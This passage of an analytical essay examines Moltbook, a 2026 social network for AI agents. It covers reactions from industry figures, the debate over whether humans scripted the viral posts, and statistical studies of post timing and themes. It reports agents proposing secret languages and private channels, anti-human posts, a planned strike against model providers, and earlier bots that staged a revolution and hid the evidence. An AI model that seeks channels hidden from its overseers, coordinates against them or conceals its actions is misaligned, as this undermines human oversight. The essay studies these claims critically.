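The reply is a fair defense of the forecast, which did not depend on any one post, but a weaker defense of the claim that an agent ecology already existed. If some of the most popular accounts were simple scripts and most comments went unanswered, Moltbook had the scale Clark described but little of the interaction.

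Clark had an obvious stake in the subject. If agents spread as he predicted, Anthropic would probably sell much more access to Claude, and his warning about downloadable models suits a company that keeps its own models closed. He did not mention his employer in the essay, though he did elsewhere in the same issue. But he also described a future in which people feel alone among machines they can't understand, which would be an unusual way to promote AI.

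### Two OpenAI employees on X

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was struck more by how far fear of AI had spread than by the agents themselves. Ross Douthat had written that taking AI seriously required "the occasional Yudkowskian moment", a reference to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Achiam called this kind of posting by mainstream figures "a quite extraordinary containment breach". He wrote that it felt like "the first second of the drop from the top of the roller coaster", but did not say whether Moltbook justified the fear.

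An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy wrote that the material would seem fake or exaggerated at first, even to people who had a good idea of what current models could do. When another user objected that such people must not have had a very good idea, viemccoy replied that much of the material came from a part of the internet, full of startup founders and cryptocurrency promoters, that was "highly incentivized to fake things", but added that "everything we are seeing is possible" and that the right policy was "trust but verify".

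This was a good way to think about the viral posts because it separated what models could do from what they had done in a particular case. Stewart's findings about the sellers of messaging apps fit it well, though verifying was the hard part. Both employees had a stake in the subject because OpenAI sells agents, but neither was promoting a product.

### Executives

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, commented on the site when asked about it at a Cisco conference in San Francisco on 3 February. "Moltbook maybe (is a passing fad) but OpenClaw is not," he said, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman dismisses Moltbook as likely fad* (2026). He said AI that can both write code and operate a computer was "here to stay".

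Altman was praising a kind of product that OpenAI sells. He told the audience that the company's coding assistant, Codex, had similar abilities, and OpenAI had released a Codex app for Apple computers the day before. OpenAI later hired OpenClaw's creator (Cisco, 2026).

Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic Labs, was more cautious at the same event, saying most people were not yet ready to give AI full autonomy over their computers. Reuters presented this as a comment on the excitement about OpenClaw, so we can infer little from it about his view of the posts on Moltbook. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, competes with Codex, and the company had recently made OpenClaw change its name.

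Asked about Moltbook on Instagram, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said he did not "find it particularly interesting". Gizmodo's *Mark Zuckerberg Decides Meta Needs More Slop* recalled the remark when Meta bought the site about a month later. According to TelecomLive's *Meta's CTO*, his reason was that the bots had learned from human writing, so nobody should be surprised that when "forced to speak with each other, they talk like us". That explains the agents' style and many of their subjects, but it assumes the bots were "left to their own devices", which people were disputing.

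Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, found some of the posts funny but called them "a performance, a mirage" in a LinkedIn post quoted in TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has one word*. He mainly worried that people would think the agents were conscious. *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about 'AI psychosis'* (Nolan, 2025) had reported the same concern the previous August. Microsoft sells AI assistants, and customers who believed an assistant was conscious could cause it trouble. But Suleyman's consistency suggests that he was not just reacting to a week of bad publicity.

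### Schlicht on a "third space" for agents

Matt Schlicht told the hosts of TBPN, a live technology talk show, that he had built Moltbook over a weekend without writing any of the code himself. For about three hours nobody used it, and he begged a friend with an agent to sign up.

Schlicht wanted to give agents somewhere to go when they weren't working. On X he had described bots spending "SPARE TIME with their own kind", according to Fortune. He told the hosts that an agent's job was to help its owner, and that Moltbook gave it a "third space" for meeting other agents. He said an agent's conversations with its owner would shape its posts, so one whose owner often talked about physics would probably post about physics. He compared the appeal to that of Tamagotchi, the electronic pets of the 1990s, saying that owners had a bond with their agents but could not fully predict them.

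Some investors had asked Schlicht how he could stop people from influencing what their agents did. He thought this was a stupid idea. He said anyone could put a million bots in a simulation without human influence, and it would be "the most boring thing ever". Schlicht saw human influence as part of the attraction from the start, while many outsiders were sharing posts as evidence of what agents did without it.

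He also said that Moltbook did not tell agents what to talk about. That was largely true, but the site's instructions told agents to visit regularly and take part.

Itamar Golan had presented the bug-reporting forum as a sign of the singularity and insisted that nobody had asked for it. Schlicht, the site's founder, wasn't sure. "Maybe a person told them to do that, maybe not," he said. People reading screenshots of the forum could not have known either. Schlicht added that he didn't really care, and the reports were useful to him either way because agents could post the exact error they had received.

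Schlicht compared Moltbook to the reality show *Survivor* and wanted AI "producers" to find the most interesting conversations so that people could share them on other networks. This would have made the viral posts even less typical of the site.

Schlicht had a lot to gain from the attention. Investors were calling constantly, and he planned a service that would let agents use their Moltbook identity on other sites, as people do with Facebook logins. He invited startups to build on it. Lichtenberg suggested that Moltbook might be guerrilla marketing for Schlicht's company, Octane AI. The company may have benefited, but the three hours without users make a marketing campaign seem less likely.

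### Steinberger and "AI psychosis"

Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw but not Moltbook, yet frightened people wrote to him about the site. Many were "screaming at me in all caps to shut it down", he said in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for OpenClaw*). When a reporter phoned him about the end of the world, he replied that Moltbook was "just really fine slop". He considered the site art and had stayed up an extra hour to read it.

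He had written on X that the messages taught him "AI psychosis is a thing" and that people needed to take it seriously. The term usually refers to delusions that develop or worsen during heavy chatbot use, but Steinberger seems to have used it more loosely. His example was people who argued with him based on something their agent had told them, which the agent could easily have made up. He thought younger people understood this better than his own generation. His inbox was not a representative sample of the public, and messages in capital letters are evidence of fear or gullibility rather than illness.

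He said nobody knew how much of the posting was autonomous and how much was "humans being funny" by telling an agent to write about the end of the world. He credited the variety of the replies to OpenClaw's setup process, which encourages owners to give an agent a personality. He thought agents built on plain ChatGPT or Claude Code would have sounded much more alike. He may be right, but Krishnan's measurements showed that even the OpenClaw agents kept returning to the same few subjects.

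Steinberger was least convincing on security. He asked what harm the database leak could do beyond letting a stranger post slop in someone's name, and said "there's nothing private in there". Fridman pointed out that the leak could expose API keys, and Wiz had found some, along with people's email addresses. Steinberger had an interest in playing down the danger because the agents ran on his software, but he said that security would be his next priority and that beginners should wait before installing the software.

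He was glad this had happened in 2026 and not in 2030, when he thought AI might be powerful enough to be scary.

### Whether a company treated the posts as evidence about its model

Alex Reibman, an X user, guessed that Anthropic "must be in full freak out mode" because its models were showing "anti-human behavior". Neither Clark nor Krieger publicly showed such alarm. Clark wrote about what large groups of agents might do, but did not discuss whether the posts revealed anything about Claude.

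Anthropic had already reported that in its own tests, two copies of Claude left to talk freely tended to drift toward consciousness and cosmic bliss. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, wrote that this probably explained why those subjects were so popular on Moltbook. It is a good explanation for the philosophical posts, but it does not account for the calls for secrecy.

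Anthropic also published two long safety documents while people were still arguing about the site. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the new model and its test results. The other document, published on 10 February, assessed the risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, which Anthropic judged "very low but not negligible". METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the assessment using outside research, its own tests and some evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

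Moltbook posts would have been poor evidence for that assessment, which covered dangers that came largely from the model's own actions and excluded those in which people's harmful intentions were central. To use a threatening post as evidence, Anthropic would first have had to establish who was behind it. Most of the agents also seemed to run on the previous model, Opus 4.5.

But Anthropic was better placed than outsiders to find out. When an agent uses Claude, its software sends the model the agent's instructions and the recent conversation, including whatever the owner has just asked for. Records of what was sent could have shown whether an owner had dictated a post, steered it or only told the agent to join in. A post that a person typed straight into Moltbook would have had no matching output from Claude. Looking through customers' messages for this purpose would have raised serious privacy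 questions, and Clark did not mention any such check in his essay.

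## The case that it was theater, and the replies

By the second week of February, many journalists and academics had settled on the theater reading. MIT Technology Review gave it a slogan by calling Moltbook "peak AI theater", and the traced screenshots and the open database seemed to support it. But people who called the site theater were making at least four claims:

- People wrote the posts.
- People set up and prompted every agent.
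- The agents were imitating Reddit and science fiction.
- Nothing on the site was new.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and evidence that the agents were imitating science fiction weakens the claim that people wrote the posts. If models readily write about consciousness and secret languages whenever they talk to each other, nobody had to write those posts for them.

### Whether people wrote the posts

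MIT Technology Review, as quoted in *On Moltbook*, reported that people posing as bots had posted many of the viral comments. An X user called joyce went further, saying that half of the bots on the site were not bots, but gave no evidence. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to argue that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", a claim that does not cover the whole site.

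The most common reply was that the famous posts were not typical of the site. Casey Newton acknowledged in Platformer that several of them were fake and that it could be impossible to judge a single post. But he thought the "sheer volume" of posts and Alexander's trial of his own agent suggested that bots had written much of the site. Zvi Mowshowitz took much the same view in *Welcome to Moltbook* (2026).

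Both sides can be right, since one is describing a few dozen screenshots and the other more than a hundred thousand posts. The volume of posts shows that people did not type most of them by hand. But a simple script can publish thousands of messages without a language model, and a large part of Moltbook was automated cryptocurrency spam.

### Whether people prompted every agent

Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agents for businesses, told MIT Technology Review that humans were involved at every step and that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". On this view, it hardly matters whether a person or an agent typed a post, because a person directed it either way.

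The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced this passage on 3 March and called the article good. But he used the words "mostly right" for a different argument, which Juergen Nittner II calls the LOL WUT Theory. The theory is that AI content will become so easy to make and so hard to detect that ordinary people will stop believing anything they see online. This worry is about attribution and would be just as serious if agents had written every word on Moltbook. In September 2026 a commenter using Nittner's name wrote on Schneier's post that his feeds were filling with material that was hard to tell from reality, and that he sometimes wished he had been wrong.

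Greyling was right about the setup, since a person installed each OpenClaw agent, connected it to a model and told it to join. But "explicit human direction" suggests that someone also asked for each post. An agent on a timer could visit the site and reply to a thread while its owner was asleep, without the owner choosing what it wrote.

How much the owner's part matters depends on what the owner asked for. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the results were interesting if most people told their agents something like "Go on Moltbook and have a good time", but "just order execution" if they gave orders such as "Start a religion". He put Captain Clawd, an agent that talked like a pirate, in the second group and found it very boring.

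For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 agent owners in July and August and then surveyed 53. They found that owners were actively involved. All 11 interviewees had configured their agents personally and given them some guidance or material. In the survey, 50 of the 53 had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds made changes at least once a week.

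However, the interviewees mostly described steering their agents rather than dictating to them. One started his agent on food affordability, then broadened its focus to finance after noticing that it was "always responding to the same stuff". Another talked with his agent at length about books and other subjects, which he described as giving it "a library card", and hoped it might "come up with an original thought". A third cared little what his agent posted, as long as it collected karma and nobody reported it for spamming.

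The steering affected what the agents wrote. The researchers had the interviewees pass four questions to their agents and return the answers unedited. One owner valued posts that raised a point he hadn't thought of, and his agent said it built its posts around "a non-obvious historical precedent". This is far from an agent developing its own interests, but the owner did not choose the precedents.

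An agent that checked Moltbook every thirty minutes would make 336 visits a week, so an owner who adjusted its settings once a week could not have directed most of them individually.

These owners are not typical of the people behind the first viral posts. Lai and colleagues looked for agents that had posted on a regular schedule for at least fifteen days, which would exclude someone who dictated one manifesto in January and left. The survey also covered only agents whose posts were more distinctive than average. Fewer than one in five invited owners gave a usable response, and those who dictated posts may have been reluctant to admit it. The study is good evidence against Greyling's "nothing", but it can't show how many posts people prompted in the first week.

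### Whether the agents were only imitating

Ethan Mollick attributed the site's tone to the Reddit comments and science fiction in the models' training, but he did not conclude that it was harmless. In a post on X quoted by Dataconomy, he wrote that Moltbook was "creating a shared fictional context for a bunch of AIs". He expected the coordinated storylines to have very weird results and thought it would be hard to tell real events from role-play.

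Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, applied the same explanation to the calls for private channels. AI characters in fiction often plot in secret, and people on forums constantly ask to continue a conversation in private messages. A model trained on both will predict a request for privacy as a likely post on a forum for bots, even if the model has no goal that secrecy would serve.

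The most detailed attack came on 12 February in the newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast critical of the AI industry. Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) called the conversations "at best interactive fiction" in *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*. They argued that a chatbot trained on Reddit will naturally respond to Reddit-like text with something that looks like a Reddit reply. They also acknowledged that nobody knew how much of the site was produced this way and how much came from people directing their models more closely.

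They added that "emergence" may depend on the observer. They drew on research showing that when models seem to gain new abilities suddenly as they grow, the suddenness can come from how researchers score them. Suppose a model has to get ten digits right to answer a sum. If it gets each digit right 80 percent of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per digit, that rises to about 60 percent. A modest improvement in the underlying skill therefore produces a large jump in a score that counts only perfect answers.

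This is a good reason to distrust dramatic graphs of test scores, but it is less relevant to Moltbook, where people like Jack Clark used "emergent" for effects that might arise when many agents read each other's text. Whether such effects occurred depends on whether agents changed one another's behavior, and research on how to score arithmetic doesn't help answer that. Muldowney and colleagues' stronger objection was that the enthusiasts had read emergence into the text without measuring it.

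Others commented on the people watching the bots. Perry Metzger, a technology consultant, told the New York Times that people were "seeing what they expect to see", as in an ink blot test. The newspaper called the site a Rorschach test, according to Fortune (2026), and Newton used the same comparison. The comparison fits the argument well, including the skeptics' side. An essay in ArtReview, for example, took the finding that about 17,000 people owned the agents as confirmation that nothing happened on Moltbook without a prompt, but a count of owners can't show that.

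But an ink blot has no correct interpretation, while some questions about a post have factual answers, including who wrote it (even if outsiders can't tell) and whether an agent later did what it said it would do. Kahn accepted that what the agents did could matter more than whether they were imitating. Because OpenClaw agents could use tools on real computers, he wrote, the difference between mimicking a plot and actually plotting "may become somewhat moot".

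### Real causes and real effects

Alexander based his reply to the charge of imitation on that difference. He set aside whether agents feel anything and asked whether each post had real causes, meaning that it reflected a true state of affairs, and real effects, meaning that it changed something outside the site.

His main example is the agent that complains about having to work on a cryptocurrency site. To look for a real cause, one would check whether the agent is working on such a site at all, and then whether it is more likely to complain when the project is going badly, with many bugs or an owner who keeps changing the requirements.

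One could test for a real effect by waiting until the owner told the agent to make money and let it choose between another cryptocurrency site and a drop-shipping site, where suppliers send goods straight to the customer. If having complained made the agent more likely to choose drop shipping, Alexander thought it would be natural to say that the cryptocurrency project had annoyed it, leaving philosophers to decide whether it felt annoyance.

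Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but suppose 100 agents had complained about cryptocurrency work, 100 others had done similar work without complaining, and their owners then offered all of them the choice. If 80 of the complainers picked drop shipping, compared with 50 of the others, the complaints would be evidence of how the agents behave. If about 50 in each group picked it, the complaints would look like mere talk.

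Under the test, a sufficiently thorough performance counts as real, as Alexander intended. He imagined a man at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian warlord so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor. At that point it makes little difference whether he is still acting. Alexander also cited Janus's theory that a chatbot is always playing a part. When someone asks ChatGPT how to cook pasta, it plays a helpful assistant, and the person still gets a working recipe.

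This is a strong answer to people who dismissed the posts as imitation, but not to those who thought owners had seeded them. If an owner writes in SOUL.md that the agent despises cryptocurrency, the agent may both complain about it and avoid it. Its complaint would then have a real effect, though the attitude came from its owner. To tell which attitudes came from the owner, a researcher would also need to see the owner's instructions.

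Alexander found mixed results in his own reading. Emma's story apparently had a real cause, but the agent that gave thanks for being spared weeks of debate had made its story up. As for effects, one agent offered others about a dollar in cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it. A few tried, and at least one seems to have been paid. Alexander was willing to believe the agents did this without human help, although the product belonged to the first agent's owner.

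Most of the other projects failed. Agents set up a marketplace where they could hire people for small tasks such as solving CAPTCHAs, but no one, human or AI, used it. When spammers flooded the comments, a few agents proposed countermeasures too vague to work. Alexander thought these proposals were probably genuine because they were so bad.

Mowshowitz also reproduces a post by an X user called CalCo, apparently the owner of Eudaemon_0. CalCo wrote that his agent became frustrated when technical trouble locked it out of Moltbook, so it signed in to X and sent Schlicht a message. If this is true, events on Moltbook led an agent to act on another site. But the only source is CalCo, who had an app to promote and did not say what he had told the agent to do if it lost access.

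Alexander concluded that the site was mostly fake by his standard, so he disagreed with the skeptics more about the future than the present. He imagined a "95% fake AI swarm" becoming 90 percent fake, then 80, and eventually not fake at all, as agents became able to complete longer tasks.

### The strike planned for 1 March

Alexander wrote that even a small strike would move him toward considering Moltbook "interestingly 'real'". An agent called ClaudeAlliance had proposed that agents strike by switching to open-source models for one day, and two others had offered to join. The strike was aimed at the companies selling access to models, not at the agents' owners.

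No report of a strike seems to have appeared, and it probably didn't happen. But a strike by three agents would have been very hard for anyone except their owners to notice. Moltbook posts don't show which model produced them, and an AI company would be unlikely to notice the absence of three customers for a day.

Alexander had also predicted that the revolution might fail for a reason unrelated to sincerity. He asked how agents that struggled with tasks longer than a few hours could organize something a month away. An agent could have worked around this by writing the date into its own task file and finding it there on the day. Still, agents would have done nothing on 1 March whether they were only playing at revolution or were too forgetful to carry one out.

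A successful strike would have been hard to interpret too. Owners can change an agent's model themselves, and some might have done so for fun after Alexander publicized the date. The choice between two jobs is a better test, because researchers could repeat it with many agents and compare the results.

### Whether any of it was new

Dhruv Batra had seen a similar panic in 2017, after he and other researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The researchers had not rewarded the bots for keeping to English, and the bots drifted into a shorthand. One wrote "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three items and the other could have the rest. The researchers adjusted the training because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, but The Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that Facebook had shut the robots down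 after they invented their own language.

"It feels like I'm seeing that same movie play out over and over again," Batra told Kahn. He thought such episodes revealed more about people, who want to see intention in machines, than about bots. He also suspected that the models on Moltbook had read the coverage of his experiment, which would make their talk of a private language "an echo of an echo of an echo".

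Kahn pointed out an important difference between the two cases. The 2017 bots learned by reinforcement, which strengthened any behavior that helped them negotiate, including the use of a shorthand. The models behind the Moltbook agents had finished training, and nothing the agents did on the site changed them. The viral Moltbook posts proposed private languages in ordinary English, whereas the 2017 bots used their shorthand without ever proposing it.

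Kahn probably understated how much reinforcement learning had gone into models like Claude, since AI companies were already using it heavily to train them for programming. The claim that the agents weren't learning is also slightly misleading, because an agent can save notes and act on them later even if its model stays the same. But he was right that no process on Moltbook rewarded agents for developing a code. He and Batra thought future agents might develop one if they learned continuously while cooperating. OpenAI researchers had already seen simple languages appear among agents they trained to work together.

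The site itself had closer precedents. In 2021, Facebook researchers described a copy of the company's social network filled with bots that imitated users, which they used to predict how people would react to new recommendation algorithms. Kahn called Moltbook essentially the same thing. In 2023, some social dynamics emerged among the 25 agents of Smallville, although the models were primitive. In 2024, Janus's bots in the Act I project tried to stage a revolution and then hide the evidence. The philosophical posts were also fairly predictable, because Anthropic had already reported that two copies of Claude in conversation drift toward talk of cosmic bliss, a finding Alexander mentioned in Astral Codex Ten.

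Muldowney and colleagues added that agents themselves were "hardly a new or breathtaking kind of technology", only language models with access to more of a user's system. That is roughly how they work. But Facebook had kept its bots in a closed copy of its network, while OpenClaw agents could read their owners' email and run commands. The text on Moltbook was familiar, but the number of people who had given agents that kind of access was new.

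Mowshowitz largely agreed that the text was familiar. He was mainly surprised by how boring and clichéd most of it was, and wrote that it looked "normal and imitative and performative". But he was confident that the same behavior had really occurred elsewhere, so he thought exposing one post did little to discredit it. An X user called shira made the same point about a post that someone had probably prompted, writing that "the pattern is way older and more robust than Moltbook".

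The logic is sound. A historian learns nothing about a war from a soldier's forged letter, but exposing the forgery doesn't show that soldiers never wrote such letters. The evidence must then come entirely from the other cases, which match some Moltbook posts better than others. Anthropic's paired Claudes closely match the posts about consciousness. The nearest precedent for the calls for secret channels is Janus's bots hiding their failed revolution, but people took part in that project and encouraged the bots to interact.

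### How the headlines changed

Early headlines were often lurid. One science website announced that a social network for AI was threatening a "total purge" of humanity. On 3 February the front page of Metro, a British newspaper, had bots complaining that people used them as slaves, and an online version's headline accused AI bots of plotting "total human extinction". These headlines are quoted in Making Science Public's *Moltbook: Snapshots of a metaphorical firework* (2026) or by Kahn, whose skeptical article came out the same day as Metro's front page.

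Within a week the emphasis had changed. On 8 February Business Today said in a headline that Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself, and at about the same time MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East published *Moltbook’s Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics*. On 17 February the Boston public radio station WBUR ran an essay on its site with an even more definite title, *Moltbook wants you to believe its AI acts independently. It doesn’t* (2026).

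Much of the apparently growing consensus that people were behind the posts rested on one MIT Technology Review article. Business Today, the Middle East edition of MIT Sloan Management Review, ArtReview, Schneier, and Muldowney and colleagues all cited it, so their agreement does not amount to five separate confirmations.

Headlines can also be a poor guide to what reporters wrote. On 6 February, AP News (2026) ran a story with a headline about security concerns and skepticism bursting Moltbook's bubble. Fortune published what appears to be the same story, by Huamani, with a headline in which agents "start their own religion and plot to overthrow humans" and a later subheading to the effect that Skynet was not here.

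Nobody appears to have studied the public discussion systematically, for instance by sorting a dated sample of articles and posts by the view they took. Making Science Public comes closest, with a collection of jokes, metaphors and film references that was gathered partly with Claude's help and not presented as a representative sample. Skynet was the most common reference. Other people compared the agents to Speak & Spell toys in an echoing parking lot, or themselves to parents outside a locked Lego store.

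In the collection, parodies and security warnings appeared alongside the fascination within about 72 hours of the launch, and the blog's author concluded that there "wasn't really a honeymoon period". This casts doubt on the idea that the public was first frightened and then reassured. The headlines may have changed more because editors chose to print different existing views than because people changed their minds.

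## What studies of the posts found, February to October 2026

Anyone could download Moltbook's public posts in bulk, so researchers soon had much more than screenshots to study. The data showed what each account had posted, when, and how many votes each post received, but not what owners had told their agents. Researchers therefore had to infer from indirect signs who was behind a post.

### Timing as a sign of human control

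Ning Li of Tsinghua University in Beijing used the timing of posts to look for signs that owners were directing their agents. OpenClaw agents visit Moltbook on a timer, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals. An owner might tell an agent to post at any hour, which would make the intervals uneven. Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap.

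If the gaps between one account's posts are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours, the average is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. If another account's gaps are 0.2, 9.0, 0.5 and 6.3 hours, the average is again 4.0 hours, but the standard deviation is about 3.8, so the coefficient is about 0.94.

Li treated accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. The second account in the example would fall between the two, despite the erratic gaps between its posts. With so few posts, the result also depends on the formula used for the standard deviation. Another common formula divides by three here instead of four, which gives a coefficient of 1.09 and would make the same account human-influenced.

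The revised version of the study, dated 12 February, covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over fourteen days. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed for classification. Their coefficients were:

- below 0.5 for 15.3 percent
- from 0.5 to 1.0 for 29.9 percent
- above 1.0 for 54.8 percent

The first version, which Li had finished five days earlier, covered a shorter period and required only three posts. It put 26.5 percent of accounts in the regular group, 36.7 percent in the middle and 36.8 percent in the irregular group. The estimated share of apparently human-influenced accounts therefore rose from just over a third to more than half between the two versions. Li attributed the change to the longer period and to leaving out the times of comments.

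### Why timing is weak evidence of authorship

A regular schedule doesn't show that an agent chose what to write. An owner can put a subject in SOUL.md and have the agent post about it on a timer, and a script with no language model can publish the same advertisement every four hours. Li acknowledged that an owner might have an agent post promotional material at regular intervals.

An irregular schedule is no better as evidence that a person intervened, because an agent that visits on a timer doesn't have to post on every visit. If it visits exactly every four hours and posts on a random quarter of its visits, its coefficient of variation will be about 0.87 without any intervention.

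Moltbook also shortened the interval between agents' visits from four hours to thirty minutes on 5 February, during the study period. An agent that posted on every visit, with ten four-hour gaps before the change and forty half-hour gaps after it, would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.17. That would count as human influence, even though the agent had followed its instructions perfectly. Most of the days added in the revised version came after the change, so it may explain part of the rise in irregular accounts.

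Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts still running in early March and found that 99 had irregular timing. Many of them typically waited less than a minute between actions, and one had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person to do by hand. These accounts worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, as a script does when it sends requests in batches.

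Li had found similar automation in the comments. Four accounts produced 32.4 percent of the comments collected by 5 February, nearly all on that one day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. A person presumably set this up but did not type the comments, and perhaps no agent decided to make them.

### The test that was supposed to validate the measure

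Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against, so used an outage instead. According to Li, Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours, until 3 February, and then reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the outage, 87.7 percent were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concluded that human-operated agents had returned first and that this validated the method.

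The paper also reports that the share of active accounts classed as regular rose from 9.2 percent before the outage to 47.9 percent between 3 and 6 February. Li attributed this to scheduled agents, which needed no reconfiguring and resumed before people did. This contradicts the paper's other explanation, although both figures could be right because they cover different periods.

The outage could also have made accounts that posted at regular intervals look irregular. An account with twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of about 1.44. Any account that posted both before and after the outage would have a long gap like this, so unless Li removed it, the accounts that returned would tend to look human-influenced whoever ran them. Li does not mention removing the gap in the first version's description of the method.

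It is unclear whether the whole site was down. Li counted 101 comments on 2 February from the four accounts that later flooded the site, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around that date, so part of the gap may have come from the data collection.

Li also compared timing with owners' profiles and the content of posts. In the first version, irregular accounts were somewhat more likely to have owners with no followers on X and to post promotional material. In the revised version, neither profiles nor content had a significant association with timing. Li took this to mean that each signal captured a different kind of human involvement. It could also mean that the timing measure did not detect human involvement well.

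### Where the viral themes began

Li also traced each of six themes to the first post or comment containing related keywords. None began with a clearly autonomous account. The first accounts to mention consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency posted at irregular intervals. The first to express hostility toward humans had a coefficient of 0.881, which put it in the middle group. Li could not classify the first accounts to mention secret languages or to use the phrase "my human", and attributed the phrase to Moltbook's instructions, which contained it.

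This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 15.3 percent of the accounts Li could classify were regular. If the four classified accounts had been drawn at random from all those Li could classify, the chance that none would be regular is 0.847 to the fourth power, or about 51 percent. The result is about as likely as not even if autonomous accounts were as likely as others to start a viral theme.

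The first account to use a keyword may also have had little to do with what went viral. The keywords for consciousness in Li's first version included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered the post too sophisticated for "an untrained system", but the models behind these agents were extensively trained and could easily have written it.

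A second argument was that the themes declined after the outage, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Hostility toward humans fell the most, from 0.43 percent of posts to 0.06 percent. But the phrase "my human," which Li didn't consider human-seeded, also fell nearly fourfold. Thousands of new accounts had joined by then, so the mix of posts would have changed anyway. Talk of secret languages, which had caused the most fear, fell the least, from 0.75 to 0.48 percent, and Li reached no conclusion about its origin.

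The data are consistent with Li's claim that people drove the viral stories, but do not establish it. Harlan Stewart looked at only three screenshots, but his findings about the owners' products are better evidence of a motive than these timings.

### The case that authorship could not be settled

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies manipulation on social media, was more cautious. It analyzed about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days and, according to Li, judged the attribution of posts to people or AI "fundamentally ambiguous". It found that people could influence posts in several ways that the site's design could not prevent. Li objected that the institute had treated the difficulty of attribution as a conclusion instead of a problem to solve.

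The institute was right about the public data. Better statistical analysis might reveal scripts or groups of accounts that one person controls, but it can't detect a private instruction that left no trace in that data.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents by 9 March, and 99.99 percent of them had just one agent. This supports the earlier doubts about Wiz's average of 88 agents per owner. But one person can open many X accounts, so the finding does not justify the researchers' conclusion that there were no bot farms. About 71 percent of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description, as one would expect of throwaway accounts.

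### How common the alarming subjects were

Estimates of how much of Moltbook concerned consciousness or hostility to humans range from a fraction of a percent to more than a fifth. They differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

| What the researchers counted | Source and sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords for consciousness | Li, posts before and after the outage | 10.2%, then 4.0% |
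| Keywords for secret languages | Li, same posts | 0.75%, then 0.48% |
| Keywords for hostility to humans | Li, same posts | 0.43%, then 0.06% |
| Identity, memory, consciousness or existence | Zerhoudi and colleagues, 2.49 million posts and comments | 22.5% |
| Manipulative rhetoric, including anti-human rhetoric | Zerhoudi and colleagues, same sample | 17.3% |
| Manipulative rhetoric, including anti-human rhetoric | *When Agents Talk*, 228,684 posts | 12.9% |
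| Groups of similar posts about consciousness | *When Agents Talk*, 4,943 posts with over 50 comments | 1.1% |
| A group about human extinction and AI control | *When Agents Talk*, same posts | 0.4% |

The 22.5 percent figure covers any reflection on an agent's identity or memory, including complaints about losing notes between sessions. The 17.3 and 12.9 percent figures cover excessive flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience as well as hostility to humans, so they don't show how many posts wanted humanity gone. The security company 10a Labs warned that its classifier probably counted too many posts as manipulative.

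Keyword searches have the opposite weakness, because they can miss hostile posts that don't contain the keywords. On 31 January two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, published 5,295 posts with a slogan that ended "No more humans", including nearly 5,000 in a single minute. 10a Labs suspected that one person controlled both accounts. Posts with the slogan made up 2.3 percent of the company's sample, more than five times the highest share that Li's keywords found for hostility to humans. The posts were spam asking for upvotes, but someone counting anti-human posts could easily have mistaken them for a movement.

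Posts about these subjects did attract attention. Those in the larger of the two groups about consciousness averaged 100.9 upvotes, and those about human extinction averaged 34.6. Posts in the largest group in the sample, about memory and context, averaged 26.9. The votes could have come from scripts or from agents whose owners liked the subject, so they are poor evidence of what agents prefer.

### Whether agents changed one another

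If agents were radicalizing one another, their posts should have changed after they read or answered other agents. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), Li, Li and Zhou looked for such changes. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects had similar lists, and measured how much an agent's lists changed over time.

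One test checked whether agents changed their writing in response to votes. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest vote scores and the three with the lowest, and compared both groups with the agent's next ten posts. They measured how far the agent's writing had moved toward the popular posts and away from the unpopular ones, then added the two figures. The totals clustered around zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

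In another test, the researchers compared an agent's twenty posts before it commented on a post with its twenty posts afterward. On average, the later posts were no more similar to that post than the earlier ones, and the results closely matched those for randomly chosen posts the agent had not commented on. The most influential accounts changed from day to day, and no lasting leaders appeared. When the researchers asked on Moltbook who its influential users were, the agents disagreed and often named accounts or posts that did not exist.

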